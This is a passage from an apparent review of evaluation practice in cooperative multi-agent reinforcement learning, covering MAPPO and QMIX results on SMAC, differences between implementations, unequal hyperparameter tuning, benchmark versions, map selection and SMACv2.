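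The number of updates per batch had some of the largest effects on performance. In single-agent robot tasks, researchers commonly divide a batch into 32 or 64 mini-batches and go through it tens of times, which makes at least 320 updates. On the hardest SMAC maps, Yu and colleagues made five passes, nearly always without dividing the batch, which made five updates. With 15 passes, MAPPO settled on poor policies and did especially badly on MMM2 and corridor. Leaving the batch whole gave the best result on 22 of the 23 maps, and dividing it into four failed on every map selected for the test.

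Frequent updates may make learning less stable by changing all the agents' policies too much at once. The effect also depends on the learning rate, since many small updates can move a policy as far as a few large ones. An earlier IPPO program split its batches on hard maps, which made updates more frequent, and still learned with a learning rate one-fifth as large.

The clipping parameter $\epsilon$ also limits how far the policy moves in each update. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, MAPPO learned slowly on several maps but reached consistently high final scores. Values of 0.2 and above often led to worse results, and Yu and colleagues advise staying below 0.2. Yet their own settings use 0.2 on 19 of the 22 maps they list, and 0.05 on the other three. A reader who followed the advice would therefore use a different clipping value from the one behind most of the published scores.

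The fifth factor is batch size. Final performance is poor until the batch reaches a critical size, which depends on the task. Increasing it further doesn't improve the final score and can waste simulation steps. MAPPO's SMAC batches came from eight parallel games of 400 steps each, or 3,200 environment steps.

Parameter sharing mattered as much as any of the other five choices, though many papers mention it in one line. All the main SMAC results use it. When Yu and colleagues gave each agent its own networks instead, MAPPO's win rate fell from 90.6% to 13.0% on MMM2 and from 88.3% to 11.4% on 6h_vs_8z, but barely changed on easy maps.

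### One name, two verdicts

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) reported in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that IPPO matched or beat the best methods that train with global information. Yu and colleagues cited that study but wrote that IPPO's overall performance in it "remains worse than QMix". Of the study's 16 maps, IPPO beat QMIX on three difficult ones and two easy ones, and was competitive on "a few more". Both descriptions can be defended, depending on how much weight a reader gives the hard maps.

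The two studies disagree about MAPPO. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared IPPO with MAPPO scores from an anonymous September 2020 paper. On corridor, IPPO scored 80% and MAPPO 0%, and on 6h_vs_8z they scored 60% and 9%. Their own program also did much worse on hard maps when its critic received the full state. They concluded that the value of global information in SMAC was unclear. Yu and colleagues later reported 100% for MAPPO on corridor and 88.3% on 6h_vs_8z.

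The table compares the two studies on corridor. The settings in the right-hand column are the ones Yu and colleagues list for MAPPO.

| | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps per batch | 1,024 | 3,200 |
| Passes over each batch | 1 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Network | Convolutional, over the last four observations | Fully connected, on the current observation |
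| IPPO win rate | 80% | 98.4% |
| MAPPO win rate | 0% (from the anonymous paper) | 100% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the earlier MAPPO failures to the critic's input. SMAC's global state omits some local information, so a critic that receives only this state lacks information that IPPO's critic has. In their experiment on critic inputs, the supplied state did worse on the harder maps, which supports this explanation. But the input may not explain the whole change from 0% to 100%, because other parts of the programs may also have differed.

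The 2020 comparison is weak evidence that a centralised value network hurts performance, because it tested only one poor way of supplying global information. The later results do not show that centralisation helps much on SMAC either. With a well-designed input, MAPPO led IPPO by 1.6 points on corridor and 3.9 on 6h_vs_8z, which are small gaps compared with the variation between runs.

Hanabi provides better evidence for a centralised critic. The global input there includes the agent's own cards, which the agent can't see and which matter a great deal to the value of a position. IPPO and MAPPO scored about the same with two players, but MAPPO scored higher than IPPO as the number of players grew.

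Lowe and colleagues' theoretical argument for a centralised critic does not directly apply to MAPPO, whose critic does not receive the agents' actions. Any benefit from centralising MAPPO's critic must come from giving it more information about the state.

The finding that PPO at least matches QMIX depends on the length of training. After 10 million steps, MAPPO with the pruned input scored at least as high as QMIX on all 23 maps. With shorter training on MMM2, QMIX reached 82.8%, MAPPO 51.6% and IPPO 26.6%. MAPPO's largest leads after full training, on 6h_vs_8z and 27m_vs_30m, nearly disappear when compared with the scores that Hu and colleagues got from QMIX.

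### Was the football baseline fair?

Yu and colleagues also tested six short football scenarios against scripted opponents. QMIX won between 3% and 16% of its games, and MAPPO won far more. These tasks don't test the benefit of a centralised critic, because each agent observes the entire game and the policy and the critic receive the same input.

The QMIX baseline seems trustworthy because Yu and colleagues' reimplementation matched or exceeded QMIX's published scores, and they gave it as large a hyperparameter search as MAPPO. QMIX played one game at a time while MAPPO played 50, but this probably didn't put QMIX at a disadvantage, given Hu and colleagues' results with parallel games.

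The QMIX tuning is harder to defend. Yu and colleagues list search ranges for QMIX on the particle games and SMAC, but not on football. They used the same QMIX settings in all six football scenarios as on most SMAC maps. The short exploration schedule that probably hurt QMIX on 6h_vs_8z covers only about 250 full-length football episodes, and a team that rarely scores by chance may need an even longer schedule than that map does. The original QMIX papers tested on StarCraft, so they had no football scores that could have revealed a weak baseline.

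In football, MAPPO also beat TiKick, a method that first trains on expert data, in four of five scenarios. MAPPO is therefore a strong method for these tasks, but its lead over QMIX is probably inflated.

### Programs that share a name

Standard software libraries may implement the same algorithm differently, just as research groups may with IPPO. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, tested this for single-agent PPO. They trained the original Baselines code and four popular alternatives with the same hyperparameters, five times each on 56 Atari games, which took roughly 10,000 GPU hours.

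The PPO implementations in Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines scored above a professional human tester in half of their runs, while those in RLlib and Tianshou did so in fewer than 15%. Tianshou's developers later traced its low scores to a misleading code example in its repository. Users who followed that example would have run a much weaker PPO without knowing it.

Even the three strong programs differed significantly on nine games. With 56 tests at a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three such differences, but some of the gaps were large. On Atlantis, Baselines averaged 2.09 million points, against 0.88 million for Stable Baselines3 and 0.95 million for CleanRL. Hundal and colleagues read the code and found that Baselines let an episode run beyond 108,000 frames, while the other two stopped there. With the same cap, Baselines scored 0.85 million.

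The cap removed the difference on three of the nine games. Two other discrepancies, in how the programs clipped and averaged gradients, explained none of the gaps. Developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL then pointed to two more, in time-limit handling and value clipping, which may explain the gaps on the remaining six games.

Hundal and colleagues also repeated an earlier study of DDPG, another actor-critic method, using a different library. The original study recommended a particular network size, reward scale and batch size, but the new results supported only the batch-size recommendation.

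These experiments involve one agent, but the assumption they test is also common in multiagent work. In a literature review, Hundal and colleagues identified 23 papers that treated implementations as interchangeable. One, by Raghunath and colleagues, used different programs for the single-agent and multiagent versions of a method and found only a small difference between the versions, which could come from the programs alone.

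Researchers can avoid confusing the effects of code details with those of a method by comparing methods inside one code base. Wijesundara, Baisero and colleagues (2026) did so for PPO's objective in *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that clipping is a particular problem with several agents, because changing teammates make the advantages noisy and push some ratios past the clipping limit. Once a sample's ratio passes the limit in the direction its advantage favours, the sample stops contributing to the update and cannot pull the ratio back, while updates from other samples can push it further.

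MARS replaces PPO's clipping with the penalty $\rho + 1/\rho - 2$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. The penalty is zero when the probability has not changed and is the same whether it doubles or halves. The penalty grows without limit as the ratio approaches zero, which stops training from eliminating an action after a few unlucky games. Across 47 tasks in eight environments, with ten runs per method, MARS matched or beat MAPPO in aggregate.

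Wijesundara and colleagues ran every method in the same library, Mava. They also gave MAPPO separate upper and lower clipping limits to check whether that extra freedom explained the gain from their new penalty, and it did not. This is much stronger evidence that the penalty caused the gain than a comparison with scores taken from other papers would be, though it covers only Mava's version of MAPPO.

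## Hyperparameter tuning as a hidden part of the method

Running every method in one library, as Wijesundara and colleagues did, removes differences between programs, but it does not equalise how hard researchers searched for each method's hyperparameters. Researchers usually find good values by training with many combinations and keeping the best, so the published score depends on both the method and the search.

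The problem appeared earlier in natural language processing. According to *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), the language model RoBERTa outperformed its predecessor BERT partly because of a larger tuning budget.

### The expected best of k configurations

Call one complete choice of hyperparameter values a configuration. Suppose a researcher tries $k$ configurations at random and reports the best score. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that a single configuration scores $v$ or less. All $k$ of them score $v$ or less with probability $F(v)^k$, so the expected best score is

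$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V_1,\ldots,V_k)] = \int v \, dF^k(v)$$

Dodge and colleagues proposed in *Show Your Work* (2019) that researchers report this quantity for every budget up to the one they spent.

Suppose two methods, A and B, are the same program under different names. On some map, a random configuration's win rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 80%. The expected win rate of the best of $k$ independently drawn configurations is then $40 + 40k/(k+1)$ percent.

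| Configurations tried | Expected best win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 9 | 76% |
| 19 | 78% |
| 39 | 79% |

If the researchers try 4 configurations for A and 39 for B, B wins by seven points on average. The gap depends on how the scores are distributed. If they are normally distributed with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 5 configurations averages about 72% and the best of 50 about 82%.

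In these examples the winning configuration is actually better, so another group that copied it would get the same score. But a search also favors configurations that scored well because of lucky seeds. Suppose every configuration has a true win rate of 60%, and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging three runs per configuration reduces the standard deviation to 5.8 points, but the best of 50 such averages still comes out near 73%. Anyone who reruns the winner with new seeds should expect 60%.

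Researchers can estimate the whole curve from one random search by replacing $F(v)$ with the share of tried configurations that scored $v$ or less. This estimate is too low on average. After a search of 50 configurations, the estimate for a budget of 50 gives the best observed score a weight of only 64% and spreads the rest over worse scores. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) gives an unbiased version and notes that a small model can look better than a large one with few trials, while the order can reverse with many.

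### How tuning becomes unequal

The simplest inequality in tuning is giving the new method more trials. Wijesundara and colleagues gave MAPPO 40 trials per task and their own method, MARS, 80. They justify this by MARS's extra parameter, since MAPPO has one clipping limit to tune and MARS has separate limits for raising and lowering an action's probability. Six shared settings with three values each make 729 combinations. MAPPO's three clipping values bring that to 2,187, and MARS's 8 upper and 7 lower limits bring it to 40,824. So 40 trials cover 1.8% of MAPPO's space and 80 trials cover 0.2% of MARS's. Equal trials would favour the method with fewer settings, but extra trials also raise the best score a method can be expected to reach. With random search and bell-shaped scores, going from 40 to 80 trials raises it by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

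The control experiment gave MAPPO two limits as well, and both methods had the same ranges and the same 80 trials. But it covered only two tasks, one in aerial combat and one in robot navigation. MARS had its largest leads over MAPPO on two other tasks, a maze exploration game (0.72 against 0.49 on a normalised scale) and a warehouse task (0.71 against 0.36), so the extra trials may explain part of those leads.

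Unfair tuning is harder to spot when hyperparameters are copied between methods, because copying can look fair. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) uses one training pipeline and one set of hyperparameters for all methods, apart from listed exceptions. One baseline takes its learning parameters from the new method "for fair comparison", and another got a grid search over eight values of one coefficient. Shared values favour whichever method they suit, and researchers often choose them while developing their own method.

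Researchers can also tune hyperparameters separately for each map, as Hu and colleagues did for QMIX. This repeats the best-of-$k$ gain on every map, and the resulting average describes a method that needs a new search for each new task. Comparing that average with a baseline that uses one configuration on every map mixes the effect of the algorithm with the effect of per-map tuning.

Finally, researchers may report the same runs that they used to choose the configuration. In the example above, they would then report the 73% as their result. Using fresh seeds for the final runs removes this bias but requires more training.

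### A common protocol from 2020

Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues made an early attempt to tune many multiagent methods in the same way in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, which compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks. They ran a grid search for every algorithm on one task from each environment, with three seeds per configuration, and used the best configuration on all the other tasks of that environment. For SMAC, the tuning task was the map 3s5z. The final experiments took 138,916 processor hours, not counting the search.

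The algorithms fall into three classes: independent learning, where each agent learns on its own (such as IPPO and independent Q-learning, or IQL); policy-gradient methods with a centralised critic (such as MAPPO); and value decomposition (VDN and QMIX). The table gives the highest average return over five seeds for four of the algorithms on four tasks.

| Task | IQL | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
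| Particle chase, three predators and one prey | 22.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 | 31.2 |
| SMAC map MMM2 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 18.4 |
| Foraging, four agents and five food items | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Warehouse, four robots in a small hall | 0.7 | 31.8 | 49.4 | 0.3 |

No class of algorithm performed best on every task. Independent learning did adequately on most tasks despite its simplicity. Centralised critics helped most where agents could observe little and had to coordinate closely. Value decomposition matched or beat the other classes on most tasks outside the warehouse. In the warehouse, robots earn a reward only for a completed delivery, and the value decomposition methods QMIX and VDN learned almost nothing.

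Papoudakis and colleagues gave on-policy methods ten times as many environment steps as off-policy ones, 40 million against 4 million in the warehouse. They argue that this is fair because on-policy methods need not take longer to train if the simulator is fast. But QMIX had only 4 million steps in the warehouse, so its failure there may not hold for longer training.

The other choice is tuning on a single task. COMA, another method with a centralised critic, was statistically level with the best algorithm on only one of the five SMAC maps, 3s5z, which was the map used for tuning. Its settings may not have carried over to the other maps, or 3s5z may be easier. The protocol cannot separate these explanations, but it does show what to expect from tuning once per environment.

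*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) built on the same code and added more cooperative tasks, some with image observations. Many algorithms regarded as among the best on SMAC and football did worse than standard baselines on the added tasks.

### One setting against the choice of algorithm

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much individual settings matter. They trained MADDPG (the centralised-critic method of Lowe and colleagues), MAPPO, and HAPPO (a PPO variant that updates the agents one after another) on 18 tasks from simulators modelled on real systems: six with pairs of robot hands, six with swarms of small drones, three with traffic and three with voltage control in power grids.

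All methods and tasks started from the same default configuration. Li and colleagues then changed 15 hyperparameters, one at a time, which gave 34 variants. They trained with five seeds and scored the trained teams in 27 ways:

- once without any disturbance, which they call cooperation;
- 13 times under a disturbance, such as noisy observations or an agent that takes bad actions, which measures robustness;
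- 13 times from the state that a disturbance had left behind, with the disturbance gone, which measures resilience.

The study's 82,620 experiments took about 230,000 GPU hours. The experiment count is the product of 5 seeds, 27 scores, 18 tasks and 34 variants, so it counts evaluations. Leaving out the 27 scores gives 3,060 trained teams.

A two-way analysis of variance separated the variation in scores associated with the hyperparameters from the variation associated with the algorithm. In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing one hyperparameter had a larger effect than changing the algorithm (p < 0.001). A researcher who compared two of these methods on such a task, using a different learning rate for each, could easily mistake the effect of the learning rate for a difference between the methods.

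The result depends on which hyperparameter values and algorithms the study tested. Li and colleagues varied learning rates by a factor of ten in each direction and MADDPG's exploration noise from 0.001 to 1. Few researchers would keep the worst of those values, so narrower ranges would shrink the effect of tuning. Their three algorithms are also closely related actor-critic methods, and none resembles QMIX. A more varied set might have shown a larger effect from the choice of algorithm.

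Some of their largest percentages need similar care. They report that a single hyperparameter can change cooperation by 190% and robustness by 1,123%, but these figures are relative to the default configuration's improvement over an untrained team. If the default barely learned, even a small change produces a large percentage.

#### Which settings helped

Setting the critic's learning rate above the policy's helped on average across the tasks, as did Leaky ReLU, an activation function that lets a small signal through for negative inputs. Parameter sharing hurt on average, as did two standard parts of MAPPO, PopArt (a form of value normalisation) and generalised advantage estimation (which blends short and long sums of rewards to estimate an advantage).

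Yu and colleagues found value normalisation and parameter sharing important, but when Li and colleagues ran MAPPO on the usual benchmarks, the effect of parameter sharing depended on the task. Turning it off cut the return from 18.6 to 11.6 on the SMAC map 3m but raised it from 12,256 to 17,261 on Ant, a simulated walking robot whose joints several agents control. Turning off generalised advantage estimation made almost no difference on 3m but cut the return on Ant by a third. Both studies can therefore be right about their own tasks, and a baseline that carries SMAC settings over to a robot task is at a disadvantage.

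Changing one setting at a time also misses how settings interact. Lower discount factors gave mixed results alone but did well together with other changes, especially on tasks with short episodes. Leaky ReLU helped alone, but its estimated contribution within the best combinations was slightly negative.

Li and colleagues then chose the best combination for each task. Compared with the defaults, cooperation rose by 52.6% on average, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. They picked the combinations by the same scores they report, so some of this gain comes from selection bias. As a better test, they applied the chosen settings to ERNIE, a training method designed for robustness. Cooperation rose by 89.4% and robustness by 65.8% over ERNIE's defaults. Luck in the search explains less of this gain because the search had used other methods. A paper that compared a new robust method with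 ERNIE at its defaults could therefore claim a large advance that tuning alone would have produced.

### Equal tuning in two-player games

The same issue affects competitive games, where it has shaped opinion about entire families of methods. In a game with hidden information, an agent that trains by plain self-play can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy loses to another. Researchers therefore built deep learning versions of three older algorithms that approach an equilibrium in theory:

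- Fictitious play trains a best response to the average of all earlier policies, adds it to the average and repeats.
- Double oracle also collects best responses, but trains each new one against an equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones.
- Counterfactual regret minimisation tracks, at every decision point, how much better the other actions would have done, and shifts play towards them.

Papers on algorithms for imperfect-information games typically included PPO as a weak baseline. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that nobody had tuned it properly. They tested three generic policy-gradient methods: PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). All three raise the expected return, reward the policy for staying somewhat random and limit the size of each update. They compared these with NFSP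 (fictitious play), PSRO (double oracle), ESCHER (regret minimisation) and R-NaD, a more specialised policy-gradient method previously used for the board game Stratego.

#### An exact measure

Win rates between two agents are a poor yardstick when strategies can beat one another in a circle. Rudolph and colleagues used exploitability instead, which is the average result of the strongest possible opponent when it plays each side half of the time:

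$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

Here $J$ is the first player's expected return. In these games, exploitability ranges from 0 at an equilibrium to 1 at worst. Computing it exactly requires searching the whole game, so earlier papers mostly did so only for tiny games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 distinct situations that a player can face. Rudolph and colleagues wrote faster code to compute it for five games with 6 to 27 million such situations: a version of Liar's Dice, and two versions each of noughts and crosses and of 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves.

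#### How they equalised the search

The study tried 50 configurations for each pairing of seven methods and five games, running each configuration with three seeds for 10 million steps, for a total of 5,250 runs. Each configuration started from default values for the tuned settings, most of which were multiplied by a random power of two between 1/8 and 8. The five best configurations of each pairing were then rerun with ten fresh seeds, another 1,750 runs, to keep lucky runs from the search out of the final results. The study used over 345,000 processor hours in total.

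None of the four specialised methods outperformed the generic ones. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO did poorly in three games and succeeded only occasionally in one version of Hex. NFSP and R-NaD came close to the generic methods or matched them in a few cases. PPO, PPG and MMD performed about equally well, and direct matches between the trained agents gave similar results.

The entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards randomness, had a large effect on the generic methods. Their best average results came at values between 0.05 and 0.2, while the PPO defaults in seven popular libraries are between 0 and 0.01. A researcher who used PPO from one of these libraries with the default coefficient would have concluded in good faith that PPO fails in such games.

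#### What defenders of the specialised methods can answer

Rudolph and colleagues list several objections to their own study. Four of the five games resemble one another. The study includes only one version of each specialised family, and it uses the original NFSP and PSRO although dozens of later variants exist. The hyperparameter search covered only numerical settings. Training stopped at 10 million steps, although all the methods were still improving at that point in preliminary experiments.

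Defenders of NFSP and PSRO can also argue that the search started from better values for PPO. PPO's search centred on an entropy coefficient of 0.05, which earlier work on MMD had already found effective in this kind of game. Many of NFSP's starting values came from an example for Leduc poker, a far smaller game. Rudolph and colleagues also used the Adam optimiser for every method but kept default learning rates of 0.01 for NFSP and PSRO. The search could therefore go no lower than 0.00125 for these two methods, which is five times PPO's default and above the 0.001 that Adam's inventors suggested. Giving every method the same number of trials does not make up for searching the wrong range of values, though nobody has shown that this search did so.

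The study tested one obvious explanation for PSRO's weak results, that each of its best responses needs longer training. Raising the range for training length twentyfold made PSRO's results worse in all four games tested. The study also reproduced known results for NFSP on Leduc poker and for MMD on two of the larger games, so gross errors in those programs are unlikely. The findings are strong evidence that PPO deserves serious tuning as a baseline, and weaker evidence that the specialised algorithm families are worse in general.

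### Tuning budgets in 2026

Several papers from 2026 describe their tuning in enough detail for readers to judge it. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports using Bayesian optimisation, in which earlier trials guide the choice of later ones, with a fixed budget and published search spaces. *Coordination Matters* (2026) tunes only the learning rate and exploration schedule of its value-based baselines, at three problem sizes, and applies each result to all experiments of similar size.

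*TANDEM* (2026), which introduces a method that combines centralised and decentralised critics, uses the same tuning protocol and the same budget per study for every method. Each trial covered all three of the paper's domains, and the test worlds came from random seeds that the search never used. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) similarly recommends using separate environments for training and evaluation, and making comparisons only on the evaluation environments.

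Yet *TANDEM* also shows how a setting can go untuned even when every method gets the same search budget. Its value-based baselines share a default schedule that lowers the rate of random actions from 100% to 5% over 2,000 episodes. Training lasts only 1,000 episodes, so the baselines still act at random 52.5% of the time at the end. Evaluation removes the random actions, but the baselines have had little practice at coordinated play. On SMAC, changing the exploration schedule alone moved QMIX's win rate by tens of points, so the baselines in *TANDEM* may be weaker than the matched budgets suggest.

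Search ranges can hide a similar problem. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of agents that learn from recorded data, includes a simple check for it. The researchers counted how often the best 10% of trials had a setting within 5% of the edge of its range, and compared that with how often all trials did. If the best trials are near the edge more often, better values probably lie outside the range. The check needs no extra training because it uses data from the finished search.

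## Benchmark versions, choice of maps and evaluation settings

Two research groups can run the same code with the same hyperparameters and still publish different scores for "QMIX on SMAC", because they may use different StarCraft II releases, maps, training lengths, or ways of combining evaluation games into a single win rate. Researchers choose these settings themselves and often leave some of them out of the paper.

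### Two versions of the game

SMAC runs on StarCraft II, a commercial game with many releases. Samvelyan and colleagues used version 4.6.2 in their 2019 paper, while some later groups used 4.10. In the instructions for *SMAC*, the benchmark's public code, WhiRL warns that performance is "not always comparable between versions" and tells users not to compare results from the current version with the run data behind the 2019 paper. Researchers can easily mix versions by accident, because SMAC accepts any release from 3.16.1 onwards and, on Mac and Windows, uses the latest installed release by default.

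SMAC appears to be easier on StarCraft II version 4.10 than on 4.6.2. *Consensus Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes 4.10 as easier and uses 4.6.2. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) also uses 4.6.2, on the grounds that SMAC's developers set each map's difficulty label on that version. It predicts that using 4.10 would not change the ranking of methods much.

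*RiskQ* (2023) used one map, MMM2, to test whether rankings carry over between game versions. On this map, ten units including a healer fight twelve. After running its SMAC experiments on 4.6, *RiskQ* repeated MMM2 on 4.10 against a tuned QMIX and two other methods, and its own method still did well. A single map is weak evidence that rankings carry over, and the test doesn't show whether scores do. *AIR* (2024) still used 4.6.2 two years after the other two papers. A researcher who copies an old QMIX score from 4.6.2 and runs a new method on 4.10 may mistake the effect of an easier game for an improvement from the new method.

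### Training length

In the 75 papers that Gorsane and colleagues reviewed, the most common training length on SMAC was two million environment steps, but later papers often used much longer training runs. Papers with runs shorter than two million steps reported widely varying win rates, even on the easiest maps.

On MMM2, QMIX won 69% of its games in Samvelyan and colleagues' experiments. It won none in *Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which stopped training after 500,000 steps. That paper's own method, which learns a model of the game and trains partly on simulated experience, won 23%. The short limit suits the paper's purpose of showing learning from little data, but its 0% for QMIX would be misleading if quoted as QMIX's performance on MMM2.

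### From evaluation games to a win rate

Samvelyan and colleagues took the median win rate of five runs at each evaluation, and their table of final results gives the highest median from the last 250,000 steps. They evaluated every 10,000 steps, so each figure is the best of 25 medians. If all five runs had settled at a true win rate of 70%, and evaluations differed only by luck in the 32 evaluation games, the reported figure would average between 78% and 79%. With an evaluation every 50,000 steps, the same period would contain five evaluations, and the reported figure would average about 75%.

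Reporting the best checkpoint (the best saved copy of the networks) causes the same problem unless the researchers play new games with it. Gorsane and colleagues recommend 320 new games in their proposed protocol.

The choice between median and mean matters most on hard maps, where some runs succeed and others learn nothing. Five runs that end at 0%, 0%, 85%, 90% and 95% have a median of 85% and a mean of 54%. Samvelyan and colleagues recommended the median to keep outliers from distorting the result, and many SMAC papers followed them. In the data Gorsane and colleagues collected, 48% of the SMAC results used the median, while the mean was the most common choice across all benchmarks. *MAGIC* (2026) reports both the final win rate and the area under the learning curve, which is larger for methods that learn early.

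Readers often cannot correct for these differences because only 20 of the 75 papers reported the evaluation frequency, and only 26 reported the number of evaluation episodes.

### Tracing QMIX across papers

To find out how much such choices matter, Gorsane and colleagues built a database of published scores, recording the map, game version, training length and evaluation method for each. Where a paper gave only a graph, they read the final value off the curve to within 5%. They tracked the scores of QMIX, which appeared in 35 of the 75 papers.

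Thirteen papers tested QMIX or a variant of it on the MMM2 map. Game version and training length explained part of the spread in their results, but a gap remained after Gorsane and colleagues matched both, along with every other detail the papers mentioned.

They also fixed the training length at two million steps and compared QMIX scores on four maps: 3m, MMM2, bane_vs_bane and 27m_vs_30m. The scores still differed between papers by more than the game version could explain. This comparison is observational, since nobody reran the experiments, and each map has only a handful of papers. Still, the result is consistent with the controlled experiments, where changes to exploration schedules and optimisers moved QMIX's win rate by tens of points.

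*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers published between April and December 2022. The spread in QMIX's scores had shrunk significantly only on easy maps such as 8m, which newer methods solve without difficulty. On the harder maps, QMIX's scores still varied from paper to paper.

### Which maps count

SMAC's developers published results for 14 maps, but the code contains more, and researchers add their own. Gorsane and colleagues counted 39 different SMAC maps in the published papers, half of which appeared in only one or two papers. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) lists the number of maps in six earlier papers, which ranges from 4 to 11.

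In a reanalysis, Gorsane and colleagues estimated the probability that a run of one method beats a run of another, first over all 14 original maps and then over six of them (corridor, bane_vs_bane, 2s_vs_1sc, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m and 3s_vs_5z). QMIX's lead over VDN disappeared on the six maps, which shows that the choice of maps can change the result of a comparison.

The final win rates that Samvelyan and colleagues published show where the lead went.

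| Method | Average over all 14 maps | Average over the six maps |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 65% | 58% |
| VDN | 53% | 59% |
| IQL | 31% | 49% |
| COMA | 18% | 27% |

In the full data, QMIX beats VDN on eight maps, ties on four and loses on two. Most of its lead comes from three maps: MMM2 (69% against 1%), 27m_vs_30m (49% against 0%) and 2c_vs_64zg (58% against 21%). The six-map selection leaves out all three and includes both maps on which VDN wins.

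Gorsane and colleagues describe their selection as two easy, two medium and two hard maps, but the original SMAC paper classes one of the six as easy, three as hard and two as "super hard". To check how unusual such a result is, one can compare all 600 ways of drawing two maps from each of the original groups. In 37 of them, about 6%, VDN's average final win rate equals or exceeds QMIX's. In another 52, about 9%, QMIX leads by three points or less. A random selection would therefore usually preserve QMIX's lead. Researchers do not choose at random, however, and one who tried several selections after seeing the results could easily find a favourable one.

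The difficulty labels can also mislead. Samvelyan and colleagues based them on how their own methods performed, and labelled corridor "super hard" because every method scored 0% or 1% on it. Gorsane and colleagues found that independent learners later did well on it. A selection of maps balanced by these labels may therefore be much easier for one family of methods than for another.

### Saturated maps and memorised battles

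Gorsane and colleagues also tracked the best published win rate on the 14 most popular maps. By 2021 it was at or near 100% on most of them and still between 80% and 90% on only a few. When several methods win nearly every game, researchers cannot rank them by win rate, and the remaining differences come from a few hard maps or from how fast the methods learn. Singh and colleagues found that researchers used the easy maps less in 2022, which helps but leaves the conclusions resting on fewer maps.

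High scores on the original SMAC also required less skill than they seemed to, because each map starts with the same units in the same places and little in the battle is random. In a game with a fixed start and no randomness, a team can play perfectly by repeating a fixed sequence of actions without using its observations.

Ellis and colleagues showed how close SMAC comes to this by training blind agents, which saw only the time step and their own identity. The training algorithm still had access to the full state of the game. They used MAPPO first, then tried QMIX on the maps that MAPPO had not completely solved. On 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane, blind MAPPO agents did as well as agents with normal observations. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, they did clearly worse but still won many games. Blind QMIX agents did well on 2c_vs_64zg, where blind MAPPO agents had learned nothing. The only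 maps on which both algorithms failed were 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

In a second test, Ellis and colleagues hid all features of the game from a network and trained it to predict a trained QMIX's team value from the time step. The error was 5% to 10% of the average value for most of an episode and peaked at about 15%. This test is weaker than the first, because a network could predict the overall value well and still miss the small differences between actions that decide a battle. The wins by blind agents in the first test show that on many maps a high win rate is poor evidence that a method teaches agents to react to one another.

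### How SMACv2 responds

SMACv2 keeps SMAC's interface but generates a new battle for every episode. It randomly assigns each unit one of three types for its StarCraft race, with fixed probabilities. A Terran unit, for example, is a marine or a marauder 45% of the time each and a healer 10% of the time. Starting positions are random too, so the two armies mirror each other in some episodes and the enemy surrounds the team in others. Units also have their own sight and attack ranges instead of one shared value.

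Each of the three races has five army sizes: 5, 10 or 20 units against the same number, 10 against 11, and 20 against 23. Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO and QPLEX on these scenarios for 10 million steps with three seeds. The methods won roughly half their games on the evenly matched scenarios and very few on 20 against 23. The blind agents failed on every scenario, so memorising a sequence of actions no longer works. QMIX generally matched or beat MAPPO, but MAPPO was still improving on several of the larger scenarios when training stopped, so longer training might have changed the ranking.

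An optional harder mode hides each enemy from every agent except the first to see it. The other agents must then work out the enemy's position from that teammate's behaviour. Both QMIX and MAPPO struggled in this mode.

*AIR* notes that SMACv2's randomness makes a 100% win rate impossible because some episodes give the two sides very unequal armies. Ellis and colleagues give both teams the same unit types when the numbers are equal, so this explanation applies best to the scenarios with extra enemies. Evaluation noise also grows as win rates fall toward 50%. With 32 evaluation games, the standard deviation is 3.9 points at a true win rate of 95% and 8.8 points at 50%. SMACv2 therefore needs more evaluation games than a nearly solved map.

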